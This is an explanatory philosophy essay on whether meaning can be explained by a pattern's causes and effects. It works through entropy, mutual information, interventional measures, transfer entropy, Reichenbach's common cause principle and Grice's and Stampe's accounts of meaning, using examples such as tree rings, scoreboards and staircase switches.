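# Meaning as a relation between a pattern's causes and its effects

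## What does it mean to find a pattern's meaning in its causes and effects?

A theory of meaning is an attempt to explain how one thing can be about another, such as how ink on a page can be about Paris, or a brain state about lunch. According to one family of theories, which can be called the causal-informational account, a physical pattern means what it does because of what caused it and what it causes, or could cause, in the world around it. Supporters of this account hope to explain meaning in the terms already used in physics and biology, without assuming a mind that supplies it.

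*Entropy, information, and causality*, an October 2021 post by the blogger SelfAwarePatterns on his site of the same name, states this idea briefly and informally. Most of the post is about thermodynamics, and only a few paragraphs discuss meaning, but the ideas in them have a long history. Franz Brentano posed the problem of how mental states can be about things in the nineteenth century. Dennis Stampe proposed that what a mental state is about depends on its reliable causes. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor built detailed theories on information and causal dependence, and Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and later Nicholas Shea brought in biological function.

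### Tree rings and light cones

The blogger's example is the rings in a tree trunk. They are a pattern in the sense of a physical arrangement that could have been otherwise. According to *Tree Rings*, a booklet from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, trees at middle and high latitudes generally grow one ring a year, and the ring's width reflects that year's growing conditions. Trees in arid places grow narrow rings in dry years.

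Suppose a pine in the dry American Southwest grew a narrow ring in 1580 because little rain fell. More than four centuries later, a researcher takes a core from the trunk, counts inwards from the bark and concludes that 1580 was a drought year. If the tree is dead and she doesn't know when it died, she can match its sequence of wide and narrow rings against wood of known age, a method that *How tree rings tell time and climate history* calls cross-dating. The low rainfall is upstream of the ring, as one of its causes, and her conclusion is downstream, as one of its effects.

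On the blogger's view, the ring had its meaning before she read it, even during the centuries when nobody could, because the drought had shaped it and it could have guided a competent reader to the right date. He describes meaning as "the relationship between the data's past and future light cones". This definition doesn't mention a reader, and the effects it covers are ones the pattern might have, so a trunk that rots unread still has meaning.

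The term "light cone" comes from the theory of relativity. No influence travels faster than light, so for any event there is a limit to what could have affected it. Ten years before the event, that limit is a sphere with a radius of ten light-years around the place where the event will happen; anything outside the sphere at that time is too far away for a signal to arrive. Stack up these spheres, larger the further back one goes, and they form the past light cone. The future light cone is the same construction run forwards, and it takes in everything the event could affect. (Strictly, the cone is the surface that light itself traces out. The blogger uses the word loosely, for everything on the surface or inside it.)

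This picture helps by placing the pattern where two sets of events meet, but it is far too broad as a definition. The past light cone of the 1580 ring contains that summer's missing rain, but also the fall of Rome and the formation of the Sun. Everything in that light cone is also in the past light cone of the 1581 ring, which grew a year later in the same trunk. Both cones therefore include the drought of 1580, though only the 1580 ring marks it. A pattern's past light cone contains every event that could have caused it, but doesn't distinguish the ones the pattern is about.

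In SelfAwarePatterns' *Pain is information, but what is information?* (2020), the blogger recalled that he used to define information as patterns that can have effects in a system because of their causal history. He then tried out the bolder proposal that information simply is causation. In the comments under the 2021 post, he wrote of "upstream causes" and "downstream causal effects", and gave three further cases. Gravitational waves come from events such as the merging of black holes and very slightly stretch and squeeze the matter they pass through, as they did before anyone detected them. DNA comes from the copying of earlier DNA and affects which proteins a cell builds. A comment on a screen comes from somebody typing, through a long chain of electronics, and may prompt a reply. He deliberately chose such different cases to make the point that, at the level of physics, they are all patterns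 with causes and effects.

### Three claims that are easily run together

The blogger claims that every pattern has meaning, and that this meaning is the relation between the pattern's causes and its effects. In his words, "data always has meaning", though people often do not know what it is. He also claims that information is semantic, or meaningful in the everyday sense, only for a receiver who knows enough about where the pattern came from and what one can do with it. He calls the distinction between semantic and other information "relative to the infomee", meaning whoever is being informed.

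A pattern can have a meaning that nobody is able to use. The 1580 ring is related to the drought whatever anyone knows, but its usefulness as evidence of a drought depends on the reader. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in the post, which says that every pattern has meaning but also that tree rings are merely a peculiar pattern to someone who doesn't know how trees grow. The blogger does not always make this distinction. In the comments he writes that the dark lines in the spectrum of starlight, which vary with the elements the light has passed through, "mean nothing" by themselves. By his own account they should mean something that nobody has yet worked out. He probably meant that they mean nothing to an observer who doesn't know the chemistry.

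The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) makes a similar claim about receivers, that a person can learn of a fire from seeing smoke only if they are aware that the two go together. But this is a condition on learning from smoke. Smoke is just as well correlated with fire when the person who sees it has never connected the two and so learns nothing about fire. Knowledge also seems too strong a requirement for some receivers. The blogger himself remarked in 2020 that the proteins which transcribe DNA do not know what a gene is for and only react to what is there. So if information in DNA is meaningful to a cell at all, it cannot be because the cell understands it.

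He took the word "semantic" from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who uses it more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Floridi defines semantic information as "well-formed, meaningful, and truthful data". A false weather report is not information under that definition, even if someone understands it perfectly. The definition also includes the word "meaningful", so it cannot explain what meaning is. The claim about causes and effects is meant to explain that.

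If meaning is a relation between a pattern's causes and its effects, whether every pattern has meaning depends on which relations count. Every physical pattern has causes, and nearly every one could have effects. If any causal relation is enough, then everything has meaning, including the scatter of gravel on a drive and the static on a radio. A theory can instead require a particular kind of causal relation, so that a pattern can have causes and many effects and still mean nothing. Many of the philosophers who developed the idea took this second position, because a theory on which everything is meaningful does little to explain what is special about maps, sentences and thoughts.

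### What the formula leaves open

The blogger's formula is incomplete until someone specifies which causes and effects it refers to and how they must be related.

The pine's ring is narrow because of a lack of rain, but its width also depends on that year's temperature and cloud cover, the soil, and the biology of pines. The ring's shape does not explain why it is about the rain rather than these other causes, since an equally narrow ring in a wetter place might be the result of something else.

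It is also hard to say which of a tree ring's effects matter to its meaning. A researcher may use the ring to date a drought, a carpenter may find that the plank splits along it, and a farmer with a private superstition may take it as an omen for next year's harvest and plant less. Presumably only the researcher's conclusion has much to do with what the ring means. A natural explanation is that her conclusion fits the ring's history and the farmer's does not. But that is a proposal for filling the third blank, the relation between causes and effects, which the formula leaves open. The proposal also has to explain "fits" without relying on the notion of meaning it is supposed to explain.

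A commenter under the 2021 post raised a version of this problem, arguing that causal relations are not enough because a symbol has to track the thing it stands for across a range of possible situations. His example is a speaker of ancient Egyptian who is scratched by a cat, cries out in pain, and happens to make the sound of the English word "cat". The sound does not mean "cat", even though a cat caused it. SelfAwarePatterns conceded that his formula "leaves a lot unsaid" and asked how a symbol could track anything except through causal interactions. That is a fair question about the mechanism, but it does not answer the objection. The Egyptian's cry did not depend on cats in any regular way. On other occasions cats would have come and gone without that sound, and a stubbed toe might have produced it. Tracing a single chain of causes, in however much detail, does not show what would have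 happened in other situations.

### Entropy, mutual information and intervention

Tools from information theory and the study of causation can measure this kind of dependence. To apply them to patterns, we need to know when two instances count as the same pattern. Drawing on Daniel Dennett's work on "real patterns", Andersen (2017), in *Patterns, Information, and Causation*, characterises a pattern by specific criteria for identifying it and a level of noise it can tolerate. For example, a narrow tree ring is still a narrow ring if a beetle has bored through part of it.

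Entropy is a measure of how uncertain one is about which state a thing is in. SelfAwarePatterns (2024), in *Entropy transformers*, came back to the subject with coin flips as the illustration, and coins are the easiest place to begin. In the 2021 post he had described entropy as the number of states a system can be in. That is nearly right. When all the states are equally likely, entropy is the logarithm of their number, and when they are not, one has to weight each state by its probability. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), Claude Shannon's formula is

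H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two equally likely states and an entropy of one bit. Two fair coins have four joint states and two bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin glued to the table has none. Entropy in physics has the same mathematical form, which is why the blogger treats the two together, but nothing about the coin depends on the physics.

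Entropy concerns one variable by itself. Mutual information is a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, and the sum runs over all combinations of x and y. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent.

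Let X be the toss of a fair coin and Y a friend's report of the result. If she is always right, heads reported as "heads" and tails reported as "tails" each have a probability of 1/2, whereas each would have a probability of 1/4 if the report were independent of the toss. Dividing 1/2 by 1/4 gives 2, whose base-2 logarithm is 1, so the mutual information is one bit, equal to the full uncertainty of the toss. If she ignores the coin and tosses another to decide what to report, each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4, so every logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information. If she is right nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

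If she lies every time, the mutual information is one bit again, because anyone who knows her habit can recover the result perfectly. Mutual information measures how tightly the report depends on the toss, not whether the report is true. It is also the same in both directions. A commenter under the 2020 post explained this with smoke and fire, since seeing either one makes the other likely. Similarly, if half of all years are dry and a tree grows a narrow ring in exactly those years, each ring carries one bit about the year's rainfall, and the rainfall carries one bit about the ring. Real tree rings carry less information about rainfall because other things also affect a tree's growth.

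Finding out which way causation runs requires an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer fix it. The investigator then watches what else changes. Watering the pine through the summer of 1580 would have made the ring wider, but sanding the ring down today does not change the rainfall of 1580. Another commenter under the 2020 post, summarising the computer scientist Judea Pearl's book *Causality*, gave an example from economics. Government spending, growth, unemployment, interest rates and inflation all influence one another, so it is hard to tell from their ordinary ups and downs which is causing which. A major war raises spending for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, so economists can see how the other variables respond. Unemployment typically falls if the extra spending comes during a recession, while inflation or interest rates typically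 rise if it comes during a boom.

### Content and intentionality

None of these quantities is a meaning. "One bit" is an amount, whereas the ring, if it means anything, means something like "1580 was dry". Philosophers call this its content, which is what a pattern is about, or how things would have to be for the pattern to be correct. A sentence and its negation have opposite contents, even though they may be equally long, equally surprising and equally well correlated with the weather. Content also makes error possible, since a pattern with the content that 1580 was dry misrepresents the year if 1580 was wet.

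Intentionality is aboutness, the property of having content. (The word has nothing special to do with intending to do something.) Brentano thought it could not be a physical relation, and his reason matters for any causal account of meaning. A physical relation can hold only if both of the things it relates exist. A stone cannot lie next to a wall that does not exist, and nothing can be the effect of a cause that never occurred. Yet people often think about things that do not exist. Unlike causation, aboutness also depends on how a thing is described. If the man at the door is the postman, then whatever the man at the door causes, the postman causes, but somebody can wonder about the man at the door without wondering about the postman.

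A child's letter to Santa Claus is a physical pattern whose causes include parents, picture books and a man in a red coat at a department store. Santa Claus is not among those causes, but the letter is still about him, so a causal account of meaning has to find that content in a history that does not include him.

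## Is information the same thing as causation?

In his 2020 post about pain, before he reached his formula about causes and effects, the blogger SelfAwarePatterns proposed a simpler idea, that "Information is causation". He credited it to a conversation with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. If the two were the same, a causal theory of meaning would not need a separate account of information, because tracing a pattern's causes and effects would be enough to find out what it carries information about.

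The blogger was responding to a debate about consciousness. He thinks pain is information that the brain uses to learn what to avoid and to plan. Critics such as John Searle and Christof Koch reply that processing information isn't enough for a mind, which needs the brain's causal powers. The blogger argued that if information is causation, this distinction disappears. He also disliked Shannon's definition of information as a reduction in uncertainty. He thought it suited messages sent to someone but not DNA, because the proteins that copy DNA have no uncertainty to reduce. This objection treats uncertainty as a state of mind, but Shannon's formulas contain only probabilities, and DNA sequences vary whether or not anyone is uncertain about them.

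He also cited a saying he had come across among neuroscientists, that information is a difference that makes a difference. The saying connects information with causation, but it doesn't make them the same thing. A pothole that bursts a tyre is a cause, whereas causation is the relation between the pothole and the burst. Even if every piece of information caused something, information would be one of the things that causation relates, not the relation itself.

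### Causation as the transfer of information

The philosopher John Collier had already tried to do the reverse in 1999 and explain causation in terms of information. *How to Find Productive Causes in Big Data* summarises his view as the claim that causation is the transmission of information between two objects or events. Phyllis Illari has since defended this view.

The view has an advantage over theories that require a cause to transfer something physical, such as energy or momentum, because it allows an absence to be a cause. One billiard ball transfers momentum to another, but the lack of rain that narrowed the pine's ring in 1580 had no energy to transfer. A lack of rain can still make the difference between one state of the tree and another, and so transmit information.

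The idea that information can be transferred also fits the way biologists talk. In *Ideal Observations*, Lean points out that the same information can take very different physical forms, and that biologists speak of it as passing between them. A song can exist as grooves in vinyl, as radio waves and as vibrations in the air. These have so little in common physically that the song cannot be identical with any one of them, though it can pass from each to the next. Collier's thesis requires information to be transferable in this way, but this counts against a simple identity between information and causation, because he takes causation to be the transfer of information rather than the information itself.

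Collier (2011), in *Kinds of Information in Scientific Use*, sorts the information that scientists study into nested levels. The lowest level includes any physical distinction, and above it are order, organisation, biological function, mental representation and finally language. Information at each level is a distinction that makes a causal difference there, though it may make none at the next level. For example, DNA can specify the amino acid glutamate with the letters GAA or GAG, so swapping one for the other changes the molecule but not the protein's sequence. Collier concludes that information has causal powers and a "tight connection" with causation, which again is less than identity. He reserves the word "meaning" for systems with intentionality, unlike the blogger, for whom all data has meaning.

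The difficulty for Collier is saying what counts as a transfer. A falling barometer carries information about the storm that follows but doesn't cause it, because low air pressure causes both. So carrying information about a later event isn't enough. The information has to travel from one event to the other along a physical channel. But a channel seems to be something in which what happens at one end affects what happens at the other, which is already a causal notion. A defender could answer that we can trace a continuous physical process without first deciding what causes what. Much of the theory's claim to explain causation depends on whether we can.

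Andersen states more openly what her account presupposes. She starts from a network of physical processes, an idea she takes from Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe. The processes carry quantities such as energy and momentum, and exchange them where they meet. Causes and effects are patterns in this network, and causation consists of informational relations between the patterns.

To make the relations measurable, she uses phase space, a concept from physics. The exact state of one gas particle takes six numbers, three for position and three for momentum, so a single point in a space of 6N dimensions gives the exact state of N particles. A temperature corresponds to a region of that space, because a vast number of exact states have the same temperature. If the gas had been at any other point in the region, the effects that depend on its temperature would have been the same. Once causes and effects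 are treated as regions, one can assign probabilities to them and apply the formulas of information theory.

Andersen warns that measures such as the Kullback–Leibler distance, of which mutual information is a special case, don't simply yield causes when applied to data. Information theory applies to almost anything, so the relations found with it may hold between things that couldn't be causes. She proposes applying it only to things that could be causes. But two patterns that can each cause something may still share information without either causing the other. To rule out such pairs, she has to rely on the other half of her account, which concerns what would happen under interventions and comes from the theory of causation.

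### The argument from high entropy

In 2021 the blogger SelfAwarePatterns stopped equating information with causation. He had noticed that a high-entropy system contains a lot of physical information, meaning it would take many bits to describe, but has "little causality left in it" unless energy comes in from outside. He concluded that information is a result of causation and suggested calling it "a snapshot of causal processing", a phrase he was still using in 2024.

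We can easily check this argument on a box of gas. Suppose a partition divides the box in half, with helium on the left and the same number of neon atoms on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix. Each atom was confined to one half before and could now be in either, so the entropy has risen by one bit per atom. In the blogger's sense, the box now contains more information.

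The mixed gas doesn't seem to contain less causation. Its atoms still collide, and a nudge to one of them would change which collisions came next. The gas still presses on the walls. But the box has lost a capacity to do work. Before the mixing, an engineer could have made the gases push pistons as they spread, using membranes that each let only one gas through. Afterwards, nobody can get that work out of the box without doing at least as much work to separate the gases again. When a commenter suggested bringing in work, the blogger agreed that it would have been a good word for what he had called causal efficacy. If "work" replaces "causal efficacy", the argument shows that information is different from the capacity to do work, which nobody had disputed.

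The argument also measures information and causation at different scales. The many bits describe the positions and momenta of single atoms, but the gas is inactive only at the scale of temperature and pressure, which no longer change. At that scale, the mixed gas takes very few bits to describe. Information and causation are therefore both plentiful at the atomic scale and both scarce in bulk.

There is a further question about whether a high-entropy system should count as having a lot of information at all. Savitsky (2024), in *What Is Entropy?*, describes entropy as a measure of how little we know, which makes the bits in question missing ones. Collier, following the physicist Léon Brillouin, counts in the opposite direction from the blogger. He takes a system's actual entropy, H_act, and the entropy it would reach if one released all its internal constraints, H_max, and identifies information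 with the gap:

information = H_max − H_act

The partition was a constraint. The gap was one bit per atom while the partition was in place and fell to zero once the gases mixed. By Collier's account, the mixed gas has lost both its information and its capacity for work, so the blogger's example is no longer a counterexample.

A week after his retreat, in *Reconciling the disorder definition of entropy* (2021), the blogger SelfAwarePatterns decided that he should have been asking what a system is disordered *for*. His 2024 post on entropy transformers counts the observer as part of the system, so if you understand the state of a complicated machine and I don't, you and the machine together have lower entropy than the machine and I do. This is arithmetically sound, other things being equal, because the joint entropy of two things is the sum of their entropies minus their mutual information.

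The word "snapshot" is still an improvement, even if the argument that led to it fails. A memory card in a drawer contains the same photographs all year while almost nothing happens to them, and it is more natural to call them information than causation. But every physical state results from earlier causes, so calling a state a snapshot of causal processing leaves open how much information it contains and what that information is about.

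### Two scoreboards and a staircase light

A simpler reason for rejecting the identity is that one variable can carry complete information about another without affecting it. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin and sends the result by radio to two scoreboards, X and Y. The boards always agree, so they share one bit of mutual information, the most they can share. But setting board X to heads by hand does not change board Y, which still shows the result of the toss and so is heads half the time.

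*Causation, Information, and Physics* (2017) describes causes in terms of "effective strategies", meaning that anyone able to control a cause could, in principle, use it to control the effect. Repainting X is not an effective strategy for changing Y. Yet if Y had been wired to copy X, the probabilities for the two boards would have been the same, with two heads half the time and two tails the other half. No formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish the two arrangements.

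A commenter under the 2020 post had already argued that information is broader than causation, because some variables in Judea Pearl's causal diagrams are connected although neither causes the other. He thought intervening on one such variable would change the other. But when the connection is a hidden common cause, as it usually is when Pearl draws a two-headed arrow, the other variable doesn't change, so the commenter's case was stronger than he made it. SelfAwarePatterns replied that the connected variables still have effects that converge on something further downstream. They do, as when someone looks at both scoreboards, but this shows only that causes and effects accompany information, not that the two are the same.

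Causation can also occur without shared information. Many staircases have a light with one switch at the bottom and another at the top, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Let X and W be the switches and Y the light. Flipping X always changes Y. But suppose people leave each switch up or down at random, independently and half the time each way. The light is then on half the time whether X is up or down, because it also depends on W. Knowing only the position of X therefore doesn't help you predict the light, and the mutual information between X and Y is zero.

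Intervening on X doesn't reveal the connection either if people keep using W as before. Someone who sets X to up a thousand times will find the light on about five hundred times, the same as if she had set it to down. But X does affect the light, since flipping it while W stays fixed changes the light every time.

A defender of the identity can reply that the two switches together share one bit with the light, and that either switch does too for someone who already knows the position of the other. This reply is fair. The example refutes only the claim that an individual cause always shares information with its effect. It leaves open a more complicated version of the identity, in which causes are considered in groups. The scoreboard example would still be a problem for that version.

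A mains supply that never fails is still one of the causes of the staircase light, since the bulb would stay dark without it. But it shares no information with the light, because a variable that never varies has zero entropy. The same goes for an effect that never varies. Edge's *Information Flow*, a short essay, observes that nobody can update an estimate of something they already know for certain. A steady cause carries information only relative to a range of possibilities that includes its failure, and someone has to specify that range.

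Mutual information can't be the same relation as causation, because it is always symmetric and an effect doesn't generally cause its own cause. Adding the order of events in time doesn't fully solve this problem, since a falling barometer precedes a storm and carries information about it without causing it.

### Measuring information under intervention

Several researchers have tried to combine the two ideas by measuring information after an intervention. Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced one such measure, effective information, in 2003, as part of the research on consciousness that grew into integrated information theory. Dewhurst (2020) explains the method in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*. One splits a system into parts A and B, replaces A with a source of noise that makes all of A's states equally likely, and then measures the mutual information between A and B. Because the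 noise is independent of the rest of the system, A and B still share information only if A affects B.

This gives the right answers for the scoreboards. Randomising board X does not affect board Y, so the effective information from X to Y is zero, while from the coin to either board it is one bit. The measure also has a direction, since randomising a board does nothing to the coin. It even works for the steady mains supply, because the supply is made to vary. If someone cuts and restores the power at random while people go on using the switches, the supply and the light share about 0.31 bits. The staircase switch is still a problem, since randomising X alone gives zero. Getting one bit requires randomising both switches together.

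Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani's measure of information flow, from 2008, deals with the switch by holding other variables fixed during the intervention. In Pearl's notation, do(x) means that someone has set X to the value x from outside. With W held at w, the flow from X to Y is

Σ p(x | do(w)) p(y | do(x), do(w)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x), do(w)) / q(y) ]

where the sum runs over the values of x and y, and q(y) is the average of p(y | do(x), do(w)) over the values of x, weighted by p(x | do(w)). The fraction compares how likely an outcome is for one particular setting of X with how likely it is on average. For the staircase with W held down, putting X up makes the light certain to be on, whereas on average it is on half the time. The fraction is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the flow is one bit. It is also one bit with W held up.

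But someone has to choose which variables to hold fixed, and if they overlook W, the answer is zero again. Using the formula also requires knowing what would happen under each intervention, which is knowledge about causes. The formula measures the strength of a causal connection in bits, but does not derive the connection from anything more basic. It also weights each value of X by how often that value would ordinarily occur, so it gives zero for a mains supply that never fails, where effective information gave 0.31.

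Paul Griffiths and colleagues designed a related measure in 2015 to study whether genes or other factors determine an organism's traits more precisely. They measure causal specificity, the degree to which different values of a cause lead to different values of the effect. For example, a radio dial with sixteen equally likely stations, each playing something different, has a specificity of four bits, whereas the power switch has at most one. Andersen objects that the measure tracks our ignorance about the values of variables, but she wants an account of causation itself. The measure also doesn't capture how much an effect matters, because the power switch has at most one bit even though the radio would play nothing without it, and so does a switch that launches a missile.

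All three measures depend on the probabilities one gives to the interventions, and this can produce strange results. Erik Hoel has applied a version of effective information to whole systems, to measure how well setting the present state determines the next one. Dewhurst discusses his example of a system with eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with a probability of 1/7, and the eighth always leads back to itself. If one sets all eight states equally often, the effective information is about 0.54 bits, or 18% of the three bits that eight states could carry. If one instead treats the first seven as a single state, the system has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the effective information is one bit, the maximum for two states. Hoel calls this causal emergence, and infers that there is more causation in the coarser description than in the detailed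 one.

Dewhurst thinks that only the description has changed. Whoever sets the coarse state also sets one of the detailed states, so it isn't clear that any further causal process is involved. The arithmetic supports him, because the whole gain in bits in this example comes from a change in how often the experimenter sets each state. The experimenter sets the eighth state one time in eight in the detailed description, and half the time in the coarse one. If we keep the original weights and set the merged state seven times in eight, the coarse description also gives 0.54 bits.

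### Transfer entropy

Often nobody can intervene, and researchers have only recordings, for instance of the electrical activity in two regions of a brain. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, is a measure for such cases. It compares how uncertain one is about the next value of Y given Y's own past with how uncertain one is given the past of both X and Y:

T(X→Y) = H(next Y | past of Y) − H(next Y | past of Y, past of X)

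If the past of X improves the prediction, transfer entropy is positive. Unlike mutual information, it can have different values in the two directions.

In his 2021 post, SelfAwarePatterns mentioned an interview in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth talked about transfer entropy, and added that it has "been shown to be the same as Granger causality". Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is an older test of whether the past of X improves a prediction of Y, usually one made from a weighted sum of past values. The 2009 proof by Lionel Barnett, Adam Barrett and Seth covers variables with a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), for which the two measures are equal apart from a constant factor.

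For some variables, transfer entropy and the usual Granger test give completely different results. Suppose a lamp has a button that switches it on if it is off and off if it is on, and each second a fair coin decides whether someone pushes it. Given the lamp's present state, knowing whether the button is pushed determines the next state, so the transfer entropy from button to lamp is one bit. But a push turns the lamp on as often as it turns it off, so no weighted sum of the lamp's state and the push predicts the next state better than guessing, and the usual Granger test, which relies on such sums, detects no influence.

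Neither test shows what an intervention would do. Suppose one of the referee's scoreboards lags a second behind the other, and the coin is tossed every second. The faster board's past predicts the slower board perfectly, so the transfer entropy from the faster board to the slower one is one bit, although neither board affects the other. Transfer entropy can also be zero where there is causation. If a timer switches a light on and off in a strict rhythm, the light's own past already predicts its future, so the timer's past can't improve the prediction. To rule out such cases, a researcher needs other evidence, such as recordings of the coin or a chance to disconnect the timer.

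### Information as arrangement

Some current defenders of a close tie between information and causation avoid these cases by using "information" in another sense. Farnsworth's *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems* (*Acta Biotheoretica*, 2025) distinguishes the statistical quantities discussed so far from physical information, which is the arrangement of matter in space and time. On this view, physical causation combines forces with the arrangements that constrain how those forces act. For example, the molecules of a cell's membrane attract and repel one another in the same ways wherever they are, but they keep some chemicals in and others out only when they form a closed sheet.

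A well-known problem is that if the forces between particles are enough to produce an event, a larger structure, such as a membrane or a brain, seems to have nothing left to contribute. Farnsworth's answer is that forces act only between particles, but patterns at every scale constrain where the particles are, so a cell can affect its molecules without adding any force. In the preprint *Causation, Information, and Synergy in the Multiscale Brain Hierarchy*, Yurchenko considers a stronger condition for mental causation, under which information would need causal power beyond that of matter. A skeptic could still ask Farnsworth why a membrane's shape counts as a further constraint on the particles and not as a summary of their positions, since a complete list of those positions would already include the shape.

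Farnsworth also uses the XOR example, as a cipher. The sender combines a secret bit with a random key bit by XOR and transmits the result. The transmitted bit and the key each look random, but combining them by XOR recovers the secret bit. If the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the key and the transmitted bit are independent, because all four combinations of their values have a probability of 1/4. The paper is therefore wrong, in that case, to describe them as random but not independent. The example still supports the paper's main point, that the information is available only to a receiver with the right physical arrangement, in this case another XOR gate.

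If information means arrangement, then it is certainly one of the two things involved in causation, along with force, but it is not the whole of causation. An arrangement by itself is also not information about anything else, and a theory of meaning needs a connection between the pattern and something beyond it.

### Does shared information always have a causal history?

A weaker claim might survive, that two things share information only if causation connects them somehow. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it an exact form in 1956. By his common cause principle, if X and Y are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause C, and once the value c of C is given the correlation disappears:

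p(x, y | c) = p(x | c) p(y | c)

The two scoreboards are correlated, but once you know how the coin landed, you can't learn anything more about one board by looking at the other. Similarly, SelfAwarePatterns agrees that a correlation doesn't establish that one variable causes the other, but he thinks it does imply "some common causation in their history". Edge's essay on information flow reaches much the same conclusion.

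The principle has exceptions, some of them mild. In Elliott Sober's well-known example, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, although nothing else connects them. A defender of the principle can reply that two upward trends aren't a correlation in the relevant sense, because there may be no correlation left once the trends are allowed for. The staircase gives another exception if someone looks only at the evenings when the light is on. On those evenings the switches are always in opposite positions and share one bit of information, but they have no common cause, and across all evenings they share no information. The correlation comes from selecting evenings by whether the light is on, which is a common effect of the two switches.

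A commenter on the 2020 post raised Swampman, a philosopher's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of a living person. The two match, but they have no shared history to explain it. SelfAwarePatterns replied that the laws of physics are history enough. But everything has the laws of physics in common, including things that aren't correlated at all. A better reply is that mutual information is defined by probabilities, and a single match is not a correlation. If two strangers each toss a coin once and both get heads, their tosses share no information. Swampman shares information with the original only if the lightning would have made a different copy had the person been different.

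The commenter also mentioned the frog, whose nervous system reacts to small dark moving spots and so helps it catch flies. He argued that the first such detector came from a random mutation, and so it shared information with flies before flies had played any part in its history. But the detector's firing carries the information, and each firing has an ordinary cause, which is light reaching the frog's eye from the direction of a fly. Chance was involved only in how the detector came to exist.

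Quantum physics poses a more serious problem for Reichenbach. In one game, two players in separate rooms each hear a question, 0 or 1, chosen by a separate toss of a fair coin, and must answer 0 or 1. If both questions are 1, they win only if their answers differ. Otherwise, they win only if their answers match. They can agree on a plan and share a list of random numbers beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions arrive. If a plan wins in all three cases where the answers should match, the first player's answer to 0 must equal both of the second player's answers, and her answer to 1 must equal his answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so the players lose when both questions are 1. No plan therefore has more than a three in four chance of winning, and choosing among plans at random doesn't help.

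Quantum theory predicts that players can win about 85% of the time if they share a pair of entangled particles and choose how to measure them based on the question. Physicists have tested an equivalent limit, which John Bell derived in the 1960s, and found that entangled particles violate it. In experiments in 2015, the measuring stations were too far apart for a signal travelling at the speed of light to pass between them in time. A plan or a shared list is a common cause of Reichenbach's kind, and no such cause can produce these results. Keeping Reichenbach's principle would mean accepting influences faster than light, a hidden connection between the particles and the choice of questions, or some other large revision of physics.

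These experiments are less of a problem for the weaker claim. The particles do have a causal history that links them, so their correlation has an origin. But that history, even when fully specified, doesn't account for the whole correlation. Neither player can use the particles to send a message. The question one player hears makes no difference to how often the other answers 0 or 1, so on Ay and Polani's measure no information flows from one room to the other. The blogger remarked that correlation at the quantum level is called entanglement, but particles can also be correlated through an ordinary common cause, as the scoreboards are, without being entangled.

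For tree rings, scoreboards and nearly everything else of ordinary size, a lasting correlation is good evidence of some causal connection, but it doesn't show which one. Each scoreboard shares one bit of information with the coin and one bit with the other scoreboard. Yet it displays the result of the toss, and nobody would call it a report on the other scoreboard.

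## How do a pattern's causes give it something to be about?

Each of the referee's scoreboards is about the coin, and not about the other board. An obvious reason is that the toss caused each board's display and the other board did not. Several philosophers have built theories of meaning on this idea, looking among a pattern's causes for the thing it is about.

### Natural meaning

People use the word "means" in at least two ways. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, compares the spots on a patient's skin, which mean measles, with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. It is contradictory to say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. But someone can consistently say that the three rings mean the bus is full and that it isn't, because the conductor made a mistake. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by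 the spots. Grice says the spots have natural meaning and the rings have nonnatural meaning.

Smoke means fire in the natural sense, and the pine's narrow ring may mean drought in the same sense. But thoughts and sentences can be false, so a theory that starts from natural meaning has to explain how a pattern can get a content that doesn't match the facts.

Grice doubted that causes and effects could explain this. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson had suggested, roughly, that a sign has meaning if, through long conditioning, some attitude in speakers tends to produce it and it tends to produce an attitude in an audience. Like SelfAwarePatterns' formula, this includes both upstream causes and downstream effects. Grice replied that people tend to put on a tail coat when they believe they are about to go to a dance, and anyone who sees them do it tends to form the same belief about them. Yet putting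 on the coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance" in the way that the rings mean "the bus is full". Stevenson could exclude the coat by requiring the conditioning to come from the sign's use in communication, but then he would be explaining meaning by something that already involves it.

Grice's alternative is that a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to have an effect on an audience, and intends their recognition of that intention to help bring the effect about. This works well for the conductor who rings the bell. But an intention is itself about something, so Grice explains the bell's meaning by the content of the conductor's thoughts, and causal theorists want to know where that content comes from.

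### Stampe and the photograph of a twin

Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper on linguistic representation did much to start the modern debate. Stampe was arguing against the old idea that a representation resembles what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem using a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, and a bad one may not look much like either twin. It is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera.

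Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gives further reasons to prefer causation to resemblance. Resemblance runs in both directions, so Judy resembles her photograph as much as it resembles her, but she doesn't represent it. Causation also connects particular things. Two tigers may be exactly alike, but if one made a set of tracks, the other didn't. Fodor also prefers causation to the proposal that a pattern represents whatever we can learn from it. We can learn about the weather from a barometer, but we can also infer from a storm that the barometer is low, and the storm doesn't represent the barometer.

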